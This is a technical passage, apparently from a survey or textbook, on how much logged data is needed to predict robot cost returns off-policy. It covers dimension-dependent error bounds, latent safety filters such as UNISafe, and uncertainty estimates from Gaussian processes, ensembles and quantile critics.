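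Distances also become more alike as the dimension grows. For two random points in the unit cube, the squared distance has a mean of $d/6$ and a standard deviation of about $1.18/\sqrt d$ times that mean. The standard deviation is therefore 84% of the mean for two inputs, 24% for 24 inputs, and 0.5% for the 60,000 pixels of a 200 × 300 image. If every pixel varied independently, the most similar image in the log would be barely closer to a new image than one picked at random.

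A predictor that learns from neighbours has to settle how far to look. Suppose it fits the data within a neighbourhood of width $h$, and the true cost has $\alpha$ derivatives. The fit then misses variation of order $h^\alpha$. About $Nh^d$ of the $N$ logged steps fall inside the neighbourhood, so chance adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{Nh^d}$. A wider neighbourhood misses more of the variation, and a narrower one has fewer steps to average out chance. The best width makes the two errors about equal:

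$$h \approx N^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}, \qquad \text{error} \approx N^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the exponent is $-1/3$ for two inputs and $-1/14$ for 24.

### A bound for deep fitted Q-evaluation

*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that fitted Q-evaluation with convolutional neural networks has almost the same rate, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, the number of values needed to describe the inputs that actually occur. This can be much smaller than the ambient dimension $D$, the number of values in each input as recorded. In the paper's example, a 200 × 300 image of a simulated two-legged walker has 60,000 pixels, but the simulator describes the walker's state with 24 numbers. Nearly all possible images of that size look like random noise and never occur.

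Their bound on the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|v^\pi - \hat v^\pi| \le C\,H^2\,\kappa\,K^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}\,\log^{5/2}K$$

Here $v^\pi$ is the expected total over a run under the new policy $\pi$, and $\hat v^\pi$ is its estimate. Ji and colleagues add up rewards between 0 and 1, but costs in that range work the same way. $H$ is the number of steps in a run, and $K$ is the number of samples for each step, so it corresponds to the number of rollouts. Each round of the method has to fit a function, and the smoothness $\alpha$ is roughly the number of derivatives that function has. The dimension $d$ covers states and commands together. The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $\alpha$, $D$ and the shape of the surface the inputs lie on, among other things, but not on $K$.

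The factor $\kappa$ measures the mismatch between the log and the new policy. Let $q_h^\pi$ be the distribution of states and commands that the new policy produces at step $h$, and $q_h^{\text{data}}$ the distribution in the log. Then

$$\kappa = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^H\sqrt{\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(q_h^\pi,q_h^{\text{data}})+1}, \qquad \chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(q_h^\pi,q_h^{\text{data}}) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal Q}\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_{q_h^\pi}[f]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{q_h^{\text{data}}}[f^2]}-1$$

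We can think of $f$ as a possible prediction error. The fraction is the squared average of that error under the new policy divided by its mean square in the log, and the supremum gives the worst case. This is called a restricted chi-square divergence because $f$ must belong to the class $\mathcal Q$, which contains sums of a smooth function and one the network can represent. The ordinary chi-square divergence allows any $f$, so it is at least as large.

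This measure can stay small even when the largest ratio between the two distributions, which the previous section used to measure coverage, is infinite. For two bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart, the ratio is unbounded, but $\kappa$ is at most $\sqrt e$, or 1.65. For curves three standard deviations apart, the limit on $\kappa$ is 90. The limit also grows with dimension. If the new policy shifts each of 24 independent inputs by one standard deviation, the limit is $e^{12}$, or about 163,000.

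Even this measure is infinite for a speed that never occurs in the log, such as 1.4 m/s. The class $\mathcal Q$ contains a smooth bump that is positive around 1.4 m/s and zero at every logged speed. Taking this bump as $f$ makes the denominator zero, so this bound does not limit the error at 1.4 m/s either.

### How much data it takes to halve the error

Leaving out the logarithm and the constant, we can solve the bound for the number of samples that are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$:

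$$K \sim \left(\frac{H^2\kappa}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2+d/\alpha}$$

Halving the error multiplies the required data by $2^{2+d/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, this gives the following factors.

| Dimension $d$ | Data to halve the error | Data to reduce the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 10 | 128 times | $10^7$ times |
| 24 | 16,384 times | $10^{14}$ times |
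| 40 | 4.2 million times | $10^{22}$ times |

Starting from 200 rollouts, the delivery robot's operators would need 1,600 in two dimensions, which would take 67 hours at two and a half minutes each. In 24 dimensions they would need 3.3 million, which would take over 15 years. If the permitted error stays the same fraction of $H$, doubling the horizon requires as much extra data as halving the error.

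These factors depend on $d/\alpha$, so a smoother cost can make up for a high dimension. With 24 dimensions and $\alpha = 24$, it again takes 8 times as much data to halve the error. However, collisions often make the cost less smooth, and the theorem doesn't apply to a jump in cost like the one at the low box.

Replacing pixels with intrinsic dimensions helps far more. Ji and colleagues compare their result with an earlier bound that contains $D$ where theirs has $d$. With 60,000 pixels and $\alpha = 2$, the earlier bound would require $2^{30{,}002}$ times the data to halve the error, a factor with more than 9,000 digits. The walker's dimension should also be slightly higher than 24, because its 24 numbers describe only its state and not the command. If a command sets four motors, $d$ is 28 and halving the error takes 65,536 times the data.

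These figures come from an upper bound, so they describe an amount of data that is enough in the worst case. A particular robot may need much less. Its stopping distance, for example, depends on its speed and deceleration, however many other inputs the predictor receives. The proof assumes that the inputs lie on a smooth surface that doesn't bend too sharply, that the samples are independent, and that one application of the Bellman equation turns any function the network can represent into a smooth one. The bound applies to the error averaged over starting situations, so the error for one situation can be larger.

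### The cart-pole experiment

Ji and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Four numbers describe the system's state, but the network received only images. These were 40 × 150 or 20 × 75 pixels in three colours, so each contained 18,000 or 4,500 numbers. The data came either from the policy under evaluation or from a mixture of 80% that policy and 20% random commands. The policy's true value over 100 steps was about 65.2.

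| Samples $K$ | Same policy, large images | Same policy, small images | Mixture, large images | Mixture, small images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 64.6 ± 2.0 | 63.5 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 2.8 | 60.0 ± 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 66.0 ± 1.3 | 66.5 ± 1.7 | 67.0 ± 1.8 | 68.0 ± 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 65.1 ± 1.0 | 65.1 ± 1.2 | 65.0 ± 1.6 | 65.1 ± 2.0 |

Quadrupling the number of pixels made no clear difference, although the bound allows for one because its constant depends on $D^{3\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, which increases by a factor of 2.8 when $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 4$. The spread of the estimates also shrank faster with more data than the bound requires. At the same values of $\alpha$ and $d$, quadrupling the data should reduce the error by at least 29%, and the spread fell by roughly 40% to 50%.

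The experiment supports the claim that the number of pixels matters little. It doesn't test how the error grows with intrinsic dimension, because the cart and pole had the same four dimensions throughout. Even the smallest dataset was equivalent to about 5,000 rollouts, 25 times as many as the delivery robot's operators have. At that size, the estimate with the mixture was still about 8% too low.

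### Commands add dimensions too

In a two-second plan, the delivery robot's controller chooses a speed and a turning rate at each of 20 steps, so predicting the plan's cost involves 40 dimensions in addition to those of the state. According to the table above, halving the prediction error would take at least 4.2 million times as much data.

A parameterised manoeuvre avoids most of this. The operators could describe a plan as "drive at speed $v$, turn at rate $w$, and start braking after $t$ seconds", which takes three numbers, or two if the braking time is fixed. With $\alpha = 2$, halving the error takes 11 times the data for three numbers and 8 times for two, not counting the state. The safe-exploration method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues also benefits from having fewer control parameters, because their number appears in the exponent of its rate.

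However, the predictor covers only manoeuvres of that shape. The three numbers cannot describe a plan that brakes, speeds up and brakes again, so 200 rollouts of the simple manoeuvre include no examples of it. A shorter description can also be identical for plans that end differently. If the operators replaced the 20 turning rates with their sum, a left turn followed by a right turn would look the same as a right turn followed by a left, although only one of them may hit the door frame.

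Intrinsic dimension can be low even without a fixed manoeuvre. Roth and colleagues' model for the four-legged robot takes 30 numbers as input, three for each of ten velocity commands. But the commands in their first training sequences changed gradually, so fewer than 30 numbers would approximately describe each sequence. A planner that proposes abrupt changes would produce sequences outside this lower-dimensional set.

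Fitted Q-evaluation adds only the two numbers of the next command to the input, because the policy determines the other 19 commands. However, it has to pass its predictions back through 20 steps, and errors can grow along the way.

### Linear predictors can fail as well

A simpler predictor can avoid the problem for a single step with good data. Suppose the engineers have found $d$ features, numbers computed from the state and command, whose weighted sum is exactly the expected return. Only the $d$ weights are then unknown, and ordinary least squares estimates them from $n$ samples with a squared error of order $d/n$. Halving the unsquared error therefore takes four times the data in any dimension.

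Over many steps, this can change completely. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that some systems require a number of samples of order

$$(d/2)^H$$

to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability. This holds for every possible algorithm, even though the returns of all policies are exactly linear in the features.

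They also assume the best possible coverage of the features. Let $\phi$ be the feature vector, with length at most 1. The smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the log is $1/d$, the largest value possible, which means that the data vary equally in every direction of the feature space.

An example with eight features shows how the error grows. At every step there are four ordinary situations and one special one. The log contains steps that start from the ordinary situations and none that start from the special one. Under one command, the ordinary situations have the feature vectors $e_1$ to $e_4$, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the special situation has

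$$\phi = \tfrac12(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4)$$

The other four features belong to a second command. If the four ordinary situations each have value $q$, the special one must have value $\frac12 \times 4q = 2q$. Under the first command, all four lead to the special situation of the next step, so they share the error in its prediction. These errors add up instead of cancelling, so the error doubles with every step back towards the start.

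After 20 steps, the error has grown by a factor of about a million. The policy's value is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the average reward at the last step is zero or about one millionth. Each observed reward at that step is 1 or −1, so detecting such a small difference takes about $4^{20}$, or a trillion, samples. The log doesn't contain the special situation, even though the situation's feature vector is a combination of vectors in the log, so good coverage of the features doesn't imply good coverage of the situations.

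Wang and colleagues describe three ways to avoid needing exponentially many samples. If operators can run the policy they want to evaluate and use the observed returns as labels, the required number of samples is polynomial in $d$ and $H$. It is also polynomial if one application of the Bellman equation turns every linear function of the features into another linear function. Ji and colleagues make a similar assumption for smooth functions, which is why their bound grows with $H^2$ and not exponentially with the horizon. The third way applies when the new policy leads to features much like those in the log. If the mean square of the new policy's features in every direction is at most $C_h$ times the log's at step $h$, the bound on the squared error contains the product of all the $C_h$. But this product can grow exponentially with the horizon. For example, a factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps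 gives about 14,000.

### A discount doesn't remove the problem

With a discount, one might expect errors to die out. Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that this depends on the number of features. As soon as $d\gamma^2 > 1$, there are systems in which the required number of samples is at least of order

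$$\frac{d}{\gamma^2(q-\gamma^2)\,\varepsilon^2}\,\exp\!\left(\Theta(d\gamma^2)\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The coverage, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$, is $q/d$, where $q$ can be anything from $\gamma^2$ to 1. For $\gamma = 0.99$, two features are enough to satisfy the condition $d\gamma^2 > 1$. Under the detailed version of the bound, the requirement then roughly triples with every three features added.

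If $q = \gamma^2$, no amount of data is enough. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is a coverage of $0.98/d$, only 2% below the best possible value. In this case every logged step has a reward of zero, and its features are exactly $\gamma$ times those of the step that follows. With $\theta$ for the unknown weights and $\phi'$ for the features of the following step, the Bellman equation becomes

$$\theta^\top(\gamma\phi') = 0 + \gamma\,\theta^\top\phi'$$

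This is true for every $\theta$, so the log contains no information about the weights.

Chen and colleagues also prove a positive result for small shifts. Suppose that, after a logged step, the features under the new policy have a mean square of at most $C$ times the log's in every direction, with $C < 1/\gamma^2$, and that a similar condition with any finite constant holds at the starting state. Each round of least squares then multiplies the existing error by a factor below 1, so errors shrink as they move back. If the weights have a length of order $\sqrt d$ at most, a number of samples of order

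$$\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^4}\log d$$

is enough. Doubling the number of features then takes a little more than four times the data, and halving the error takes 16 times.

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit on $C$ is 1.02. If one of the features is the forward speed, and the new policy commands 1.4 m/s where the log has 1.0, the mean square of that feature rises by a factor of 1.96, so the condition fails by a wide margin. A discount of 0.7 would raise the limit to 2.04, but the predictor would then give little weight to anything more than about three steps (0.3 seconds) ahead.

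Both lower bounds show that a short list of perfect features and well-spread data are not enough to guarantee an accurate prediction. Engineers also need a reason to believe that errors don't grow from step to step. Both bounds use systems built to be difficult, so they don't show that a typical robot needs exponentially many rollouts.

### Safety information lost in compression

In practice, engineers train an encoder, like the one in a world model, because they don't have the 24 numbers behind an image. The predictor takes the encoder's compressed output, the latent state, as input. Whether this reduces prediction error depends on what information the encoder leaves out.

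In their 2023 study of the racing car and the cart and pole, Mao and colleagues compressed images of 4,096 pixels into latent states of 32 numbers. Evaluators that judged safety from these latent states did particularly poorly, and the researchers concluded that the latent states had not preserved safety information. Their training method included an optional term to prevent this, which penalized the encoder when an image reconstructed from the latent state received the wrong safety verdict.

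The extended 2025 study by Mao and colleagues was more favourable. On ordinary images, evaluators of latent states had F1 scores between 97% and almost 100%, within about one percentage point of evaluators that used the images. On strongly distorted images, the scores of both kinds dropped to between 64% and 69% for the racing car and the cart and pole, but stayed above 92% for the Donkey Car.

The F1 score does not show how often each evaluator classifies unsafe cases as safe. For the racing car, the latent-state evaluator made this error in 2.2% of unsafe cases on ordinary images, compared with 0.4% for the image evaluator. On distorted images, the rates were 31% for the latent-state evaluator and 53% for the image evaluator. Compression can therefore remove distracting detail as well as useful information, and average accuracy on familiar images is a poor guide to which effect is larger.

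### Measuring what a latent state can't separate

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this loss directly. A latent safety filter uses the latent state to allow or block a planned action. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, no classifier using that state can separate them, so a cautious filter will block the action in both.

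Two logged steps almost never have exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues group similar ones into cells. They divide the latent states into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 bins, which gives 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe steps, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

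Suppose there are three cells. The first has 90 safe steps and no unsafe ones, the second has 60 safe and 1 unsafe, and the third has 50 safe and 20 unsafe. The second and third cells contain 110 of the 200 safe steps, so the overlap is 55%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and allows none of the logged unsafe steps must refuse both of those cells, so it refuses at least 55% of the safe steps. If it allows the first cell, it refuses exactly 55%.

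In the test, a planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random place. The encoders receive two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action consists of five pushes, each described by two numbers. The classifiers take all ten numbers as input, while the cells use only the sum of the five pushes, which is two numbers. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

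Mootz and colleagues compared three designs for a safety filter. The first trains a world model without safety labels and puts a classifier on its latent state. The second adds safety-label prediction to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for safety. The team set each filter's threshold to allow about 2% of the unsafe actions.

| Design | Numbers in the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
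|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 192 | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 192 | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 20 | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

The separate encoder had less than half the overlap of the other two, and its filter blocked about half as many safe actions as theirs did. With this filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%. With the other two filters, at most 1% of runs ended in contact with a wall, but the filters stopped the ball short of its goal in more than 60% of the runs where the goal was reachable.

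Mootz and colleagues tested what the encoders had dropped, using 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the plain world model distinguished none of the pairs, the one on the jointly trained model 10%, and the one with the safety encoder 86%. The plain world model had encoded almost nothing about the block, although it was visible in the images. Its filter still allowed only 2% of all unsafe actions, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The filter with the safety encoder allowed 3% of these block-related unsafe actions.

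Having fewer dimensions doesn't alone explain the safety encoder's success. The same kind of classifier, given the ball's and block's true positions and the ball's velocity, refused 26% of the safe actions, more than one given the 20 learned numbers. A small classifier can probably use the information more easily in the form of those 20 numbers. The designs also differ in network type and training labels, and all the results come from one maze and one world model.

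The overlap depends on the number of cells. With 200 cells instead of 100, it fell to about 85% for the plain world model and 37% for the safety encoder. If every logged step had its own cell, it would be zero for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells, but a low value proves little without such a comparison.

The overlap also covers only logged actions, so it can miss errors that appear at an untried speed. At 1.0 m/s, the delivery robot stops within 0.5 m, so no safety label in the log depends on whether a wall is 0.9 m or 1.1 m away. An encoder trained only on those labels may give both distances the same latent state and still have a low overlap. At 1.4 m/s, the robot needs 0.98 m to stop, so it would hit a wall 0.9 m away but not one 1.1 m away.

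## Measuring the uncertainty of a predicted cost return

A predictor outputs a cost for 1.4 m/s even if its data contain no evidence about that speed. Operators therefore want a second number that gets larger as fewer similar rollouts support the prediction. This number has to measure epistemic uncertainty rather than the scatter of costs in the log, which mostly reflects chance.

Slow runs can't show how wrong a prediction at 1.4 m/s is, so any measure of uncertainty at that speed depends on an assumption, such as the choice of kernel or how a neural network extrapolates.

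### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts with a prior mean $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$, where $x$ contains the state and the command. After $N$ observations $y$ with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, its posterior mean and variance are

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + k(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(y-m)$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k(x)$$

Here $k(x)$ and $K$ contain the same kinds of similarities as in the kernel safety model of Brogat-Motte and colleagues. The variance $\sigma^2$ is epistemic, meaning it comes from limited data, while $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance due to chance. If the robot repeats one command 100 times, $\sigma^2$ for that command falls to about a hundredth of $\sigma_n^2$, which stays the same.

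The kernel determines how fast $\sigma$ rises with distance from the data. Suppose the operators know exactly how the robot brakes at 1.0 m/s and use a Gaussian kernel. The table gives $\sigma$ at two untried speeds as a share of its value before any data were collected.

| Length scale of the kernel (m/s) | At 1.2 m/s | At 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

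Engineers often choose the length scale that fits the log best. If braking hardly varies below 1.0 m/s, that length scale is long, and $\sigma$ at 1.4 m/s is small. If the brakes then fade above 1.2 m/s, the error would be far outside the predicted range.

Even with the right kernel, the usual band of two standard deviations contains the true value about 95% of the time at any one input, but much less often at all inputs together. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws complete functions from the posterior and records how many standard deviations each one is from the mean at its farthest point on a grid of states and commands. It then chooses a multiplier for the standard deviation so that about 90% of the draws stay within the band across the whole grid.

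In a test with two state variables, one command and 100 noise-free observations, that multiplier was 4.73. The resulting safe set contained 75% of the truly safe states. The band held with the intended probability, but Oh and colleagues had drawn the true dynamics from the same Gaussian process that their method assumed.

The computation grows with the cube of the number of observations. Fitting all 60,000 steps in the delivery robot's log would take 27 million times as much work as fitting 200 measured stops.

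### From uncertain dynamics to a spread of cost returns

A Gaussian process fitted to the robot's motion gives the uncertainty of the next state, but the operators want the uncertainty of the cost return. They can draw several complete dynamics functions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ from the posterior and simulate the policy in each:

$$J_m = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t \;\middle|\; \text{dynamics } f^m\right], \qquad m = 1,\dots,M$$

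Repeated runs under one function differ only by chance, and the average removes that difference. The spread of $J_1,\dots,J_M$ is therefore epistemic.

Suppose the robot has to brake from 1.2 m/s, and five draws give average decelerations of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 and 0.8 m/s². The stopping distances are 0.60, 0.65, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.90 m. The sensors detect the low box from 0.8 m away, so the robot hits it in one of the five simulations. In a single simulation with the mean deceleration of 1.01 m/s², the robot stops after 0.71 m, so the risk of a collision does not show up.

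Vignola and colleagues require a policy to meet its cost limit under every sampled function. In the version they analyse, the functions come from the prior, and the algorithm clips them to the posterior's confidence band as data arrive. They used 30 functions on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The policies stayed within the limit in every episode and earned close to the best possible reward. When the limit applied only to the mean dynamics, the policies broke it in both tasks.

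Thirty functions are far fewer than the guarantee requires. The proof needs at least one draw to lie within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, which has probability $1-\delta$ if

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-e^{-n\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of state variables, and $B$ limits how far the true dynamics differ from the prior mean, measured in the kernel's norm. The term $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random draw for one variable stays within $\zeta$ of the prior mean everywhere. With four state variables, $B=2$, $\phi(\zeta)=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 490,000 functions. Vignola and colleagues call it conservative and report that far fewer functions were enough in practice.

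As a shortcut, the simulation in their main experiments also draws a new error at every step instead of keeping one function for a whole run. This can hide a lasting problem such as weak brakes. The five decelerations above have a standard deviation of about 0.14 m/s². If they follow a normal distribution, about 21% of complete draws fall below the 0.9 m/s² the robot needs to stop in time. Braking takes about 12 steps, so with a fresh draw at each step the errors largely average out, and the predicted collision probability drops to about 0.3%. In the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the shortcut caused no violations, and rewards were about the same as with complete functions.

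Vignola and colleagues also tested a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The model's input had 45 numbers because it included recent measurements and commands. Gaussian processes have difficulty with inputs that large, so the team used five neural networks instead. After training on 25,000 recorded real steps, the car learned for 75 more episodes in each of three repetitions. It stayed within its budget for collision energy, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. The theoretical guarantee does not cover the neural networks.

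### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, engineers train $K$ networks on the same task from different random initial weights, and sometimes on different resamples of the log. They use the average as the prediction and the spread as its uncertainty:

$$\bar Q = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K Q_k, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K (Q_k-\bar Q)^2$$

Training and prediction take about $K$ times as long as for one network, but the time does not grow cubically with the amount of data. Where data are plentiful, the ensemble members should agree on the expected cost even if individual runs vary a lot, so $s$ mainly measures epistemic uncertainty.

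The spread can also be small where there are no data. Suppose the true expected cost at 1.4 m/s is 0.30, and five critics trained on slow runs predict 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The mean is 0.02 and $s$ is 0.007. The true cost is about 40 standard deviations above the mean, so adding two or three would hardly help. The predictions are similar because the critics all fitted a nearly flat function to costs that were nearly all zero, and extended it in the same way. Resampling the log would not change this, since no resample would contain a fast run.

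Five members can also miss a danger by chance. If a fifth of the plausible dynamics lead to a collision and each member is like an independent draw from them, the probability that none of the five predicts a collision is 33%. With 30 members, it is about 0.1%.

One remedy is to build some knowledge of the machine into the networks. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) assumes that the state $x$ changes at the rate $f_1(x)+f_2(x)u$, which is linear in the command $u$. Each member of the ensemble has one network for $f_1$ and one for $f_2$, and the spread of the members' predictions gives a separate error limit for each function. The limit on $f_2$ is multiplied by the command, so a 40% larger command increases that part of the uncertainty by 40%, even if no rollout contains that command. The paper calls the measure heuristic, and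 its safety guarantee holds only if the real errors stay within the limits. The linearity assumption would also fail for a motor whose response levels off at large commands.

An early experiment found that disagreement among networks could be more useful as a warning than averaging their predictions was for choosing actions. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, first trained agents to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid without stepping on a lava square. Agents that handled their training grids perfectly still stepped on lava in new ones. Averaging the predictions of nine networks significantly reduced how often this happened.

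The same approach made little difference in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to jump over lava. Five agents choosing actions by average or majority vote did about as well as one. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because a bad jump in CoinRun leads to a fall several steps later, while on the grid the catastrophe follows immediately.

They then combined the mean and the standard deviation of the five agents' value predictions into a warning score and tested it on 1,000 new levels. Including the standard deviation improved the warnings most when the agents had trained on only ten levels and the fall was one step away. It helped less for falls up to ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. The new levels contained the same kind of danger as the training levels, so this experiment did not test unfamiliar hazards.

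### UNISafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) goes further by using disagreement to decide when to override a robot, and tests this on a robot arm. Its method, UNISafe, works with the latent states of a world model, which can predict a familiar outcome for an unfamiliar event. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that is missing from the data, but the model predicts images of the car jumping to a safe place. Because the predicted state looks normal, UNISafe measures the uncertainty of the step that leads to it, using the latent state and the command together.

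They first train the world model, freeze it, and then train five or ten smaller networks to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The variance represents chance, and the disagreement between the distributions represents lack of data. The measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

$$u = H_2\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H_2(p_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\ln\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

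The entropy $H_2$ is larger for a wider distribution. The formula takes the entropy of the average distribution and subtracts the average entropy of the members. For two members with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, this gives

$$u = -\ln\frac{1+e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}$$

Seo and colleagues reject the plain variance of the members' means, arguing that it mixes uncertainty from lack of data with randomness in the system. Suppose two members predict positions 0.2 m apart. If both predict random variation of 0.1 m, $u$ is 0.38, but if both predict 0.4 m, $u$ is only 0.03. The variance of the means is the same in both cases, so a filter based on it could block a command just because the system is noisy. However, $u$ can never exceed $\ln K$, which is 1.61 for five members, so it can't distinguish strong from extreme disagreement.

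Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon$ from held-out data. For each of the robot arm's 30 held-out trajectories, they found the value of $u$ that 90% of the steps stayed below. They then sorted these 30 values from lowest to highest and used the 28th as $\epsilon$. For a new trajectory of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$ on no more than a tenth of the steps. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar step.

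Uncertainty then enters the calculation of which states are safe. Let $\ell(z)$ be a learned safety margin that is negative in a known failure. UNISafe replaces it with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor and $u$ is the uncertainty of the step that led to $z$. A step with $u>\epsilon$ therefore counts as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe. The value of a state is the worst margin on the best available path:

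$$V = \min\left\{\tilde\ell,\ \max_a V'\right\}$$

Here $V'$ is the value after command $a$. (Training uses a discounted version.) $V$ is negative if every command eventually leads to a known failure or an uncertain step. The filter can therefore intervene while the robot can still avoid both. It replaces a proposed command if the command's uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$ or the next state's value is too low. In an extended version, the robot stops and asks for help if the replacement command is also too uncertain.

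In the first test, 1,000 training trajectories of a simulated car never entered the forbidden area. UNISafe classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe and recognized 93% of the safe ones. With plain ensemble variance, the figures were 3% and 89%, so the two measures were about equally accurate. A third measure, which ignored the command and considered only how unusual the latent state looked, classified 44% of the unsafe states as safe. The threshold $\epsilon$ mattered more than the choice between the two ensemble measures. Raising it by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that UNISafe classified as safe from 5% to 56%.

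The second test added an obstacle and 50 random trajectories, some of which hit it. Counting uncertainty as failure reduced the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 30% to 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe in 82% of runs, compared with 63% without the uncertainty term. The benefit disappeared when 500 random trajectories gave better coverage, and both filters then had a balanced accuracy of 97%. For this task, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position, which a real robot may not know, to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped area.

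A simulated robot arm then had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model trained on 3,000 trajectories, and the test covered 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Failed | Finished safely | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| With plain ensemble variance | 18% | 54% | 28% |
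| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Filtering by plain variance gave a slightly lower failure rate than UNISafe, although Seo and colleagues describe UNISafe's rate as the lowest. The variance filter achieved this by stopping more actions, and the arm finished fewer tasks with it than with no filter. When the blocks varied in size, weight and friction, UNISafe reduced failures from 52% to 22%, while a filter for known failures only reduced them to 49%.

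The last test used a real arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. The training data had 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse. With the filter for known failures, 82% still failed, compared with 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe replaced 19% of the commands, and the other filter replaced 8%. Because every replayed sequence was dangerous, the replays don't show how often UNISafe would interrupt a safe one, but a person steering the arm could still extract blocks with UNISafe on.

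Computing the latent state and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer, and the ensemble needs 2 to 4 GB of graphics memory. Seo and colleagues warn that a low $u$ doesn't prove a prediction correct, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own errors. All ensemble members train on latent states from the same encoder, so if it doesn't distinguish a wall 0.9 m away from one 1.1 m away, they can all predict the same wrong outcome.

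### Quantile critics

A quantile critic predicts the whole distribution of the cost return instead of its average. It outputs several values $q$, each for a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and aims for a share $\tau$ of the cost returns to fall at or below $q$. To train it, engineers minimise the quantile loss

$$\rho_\tau(G-q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(G-q) & \text{if } G\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-G) & \text{if } G<q\end{cases}$$

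For $\tau=0.95$, the loss penalizes a value that is too low 19 times as heavily per unit as one that is too high, which pushes $q$ towards the upper end of the distribution. Suppose 90% of runs at some speed have a cost of 0 and 10% have a cost of 20. A critic with ten levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, would learn a value of 0 for the nine lower levels and 20 for the highest. These average 2, which is the true expected cost.

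This distribution is wide because outcomes vary by chance, so it would look the same after a million runs. The width is a useful warning that a command sometimes ends badly, but it doesn't measure how much the critic has learned about the command. For an untried speed, the distribution can be narrow even though the critic has no data there. If every logged run had zero cost, the network outputs only zeros for the logged speeds and will probably do the same at 1.4 m/s, which makes the predicted distribution as narrow as possible.

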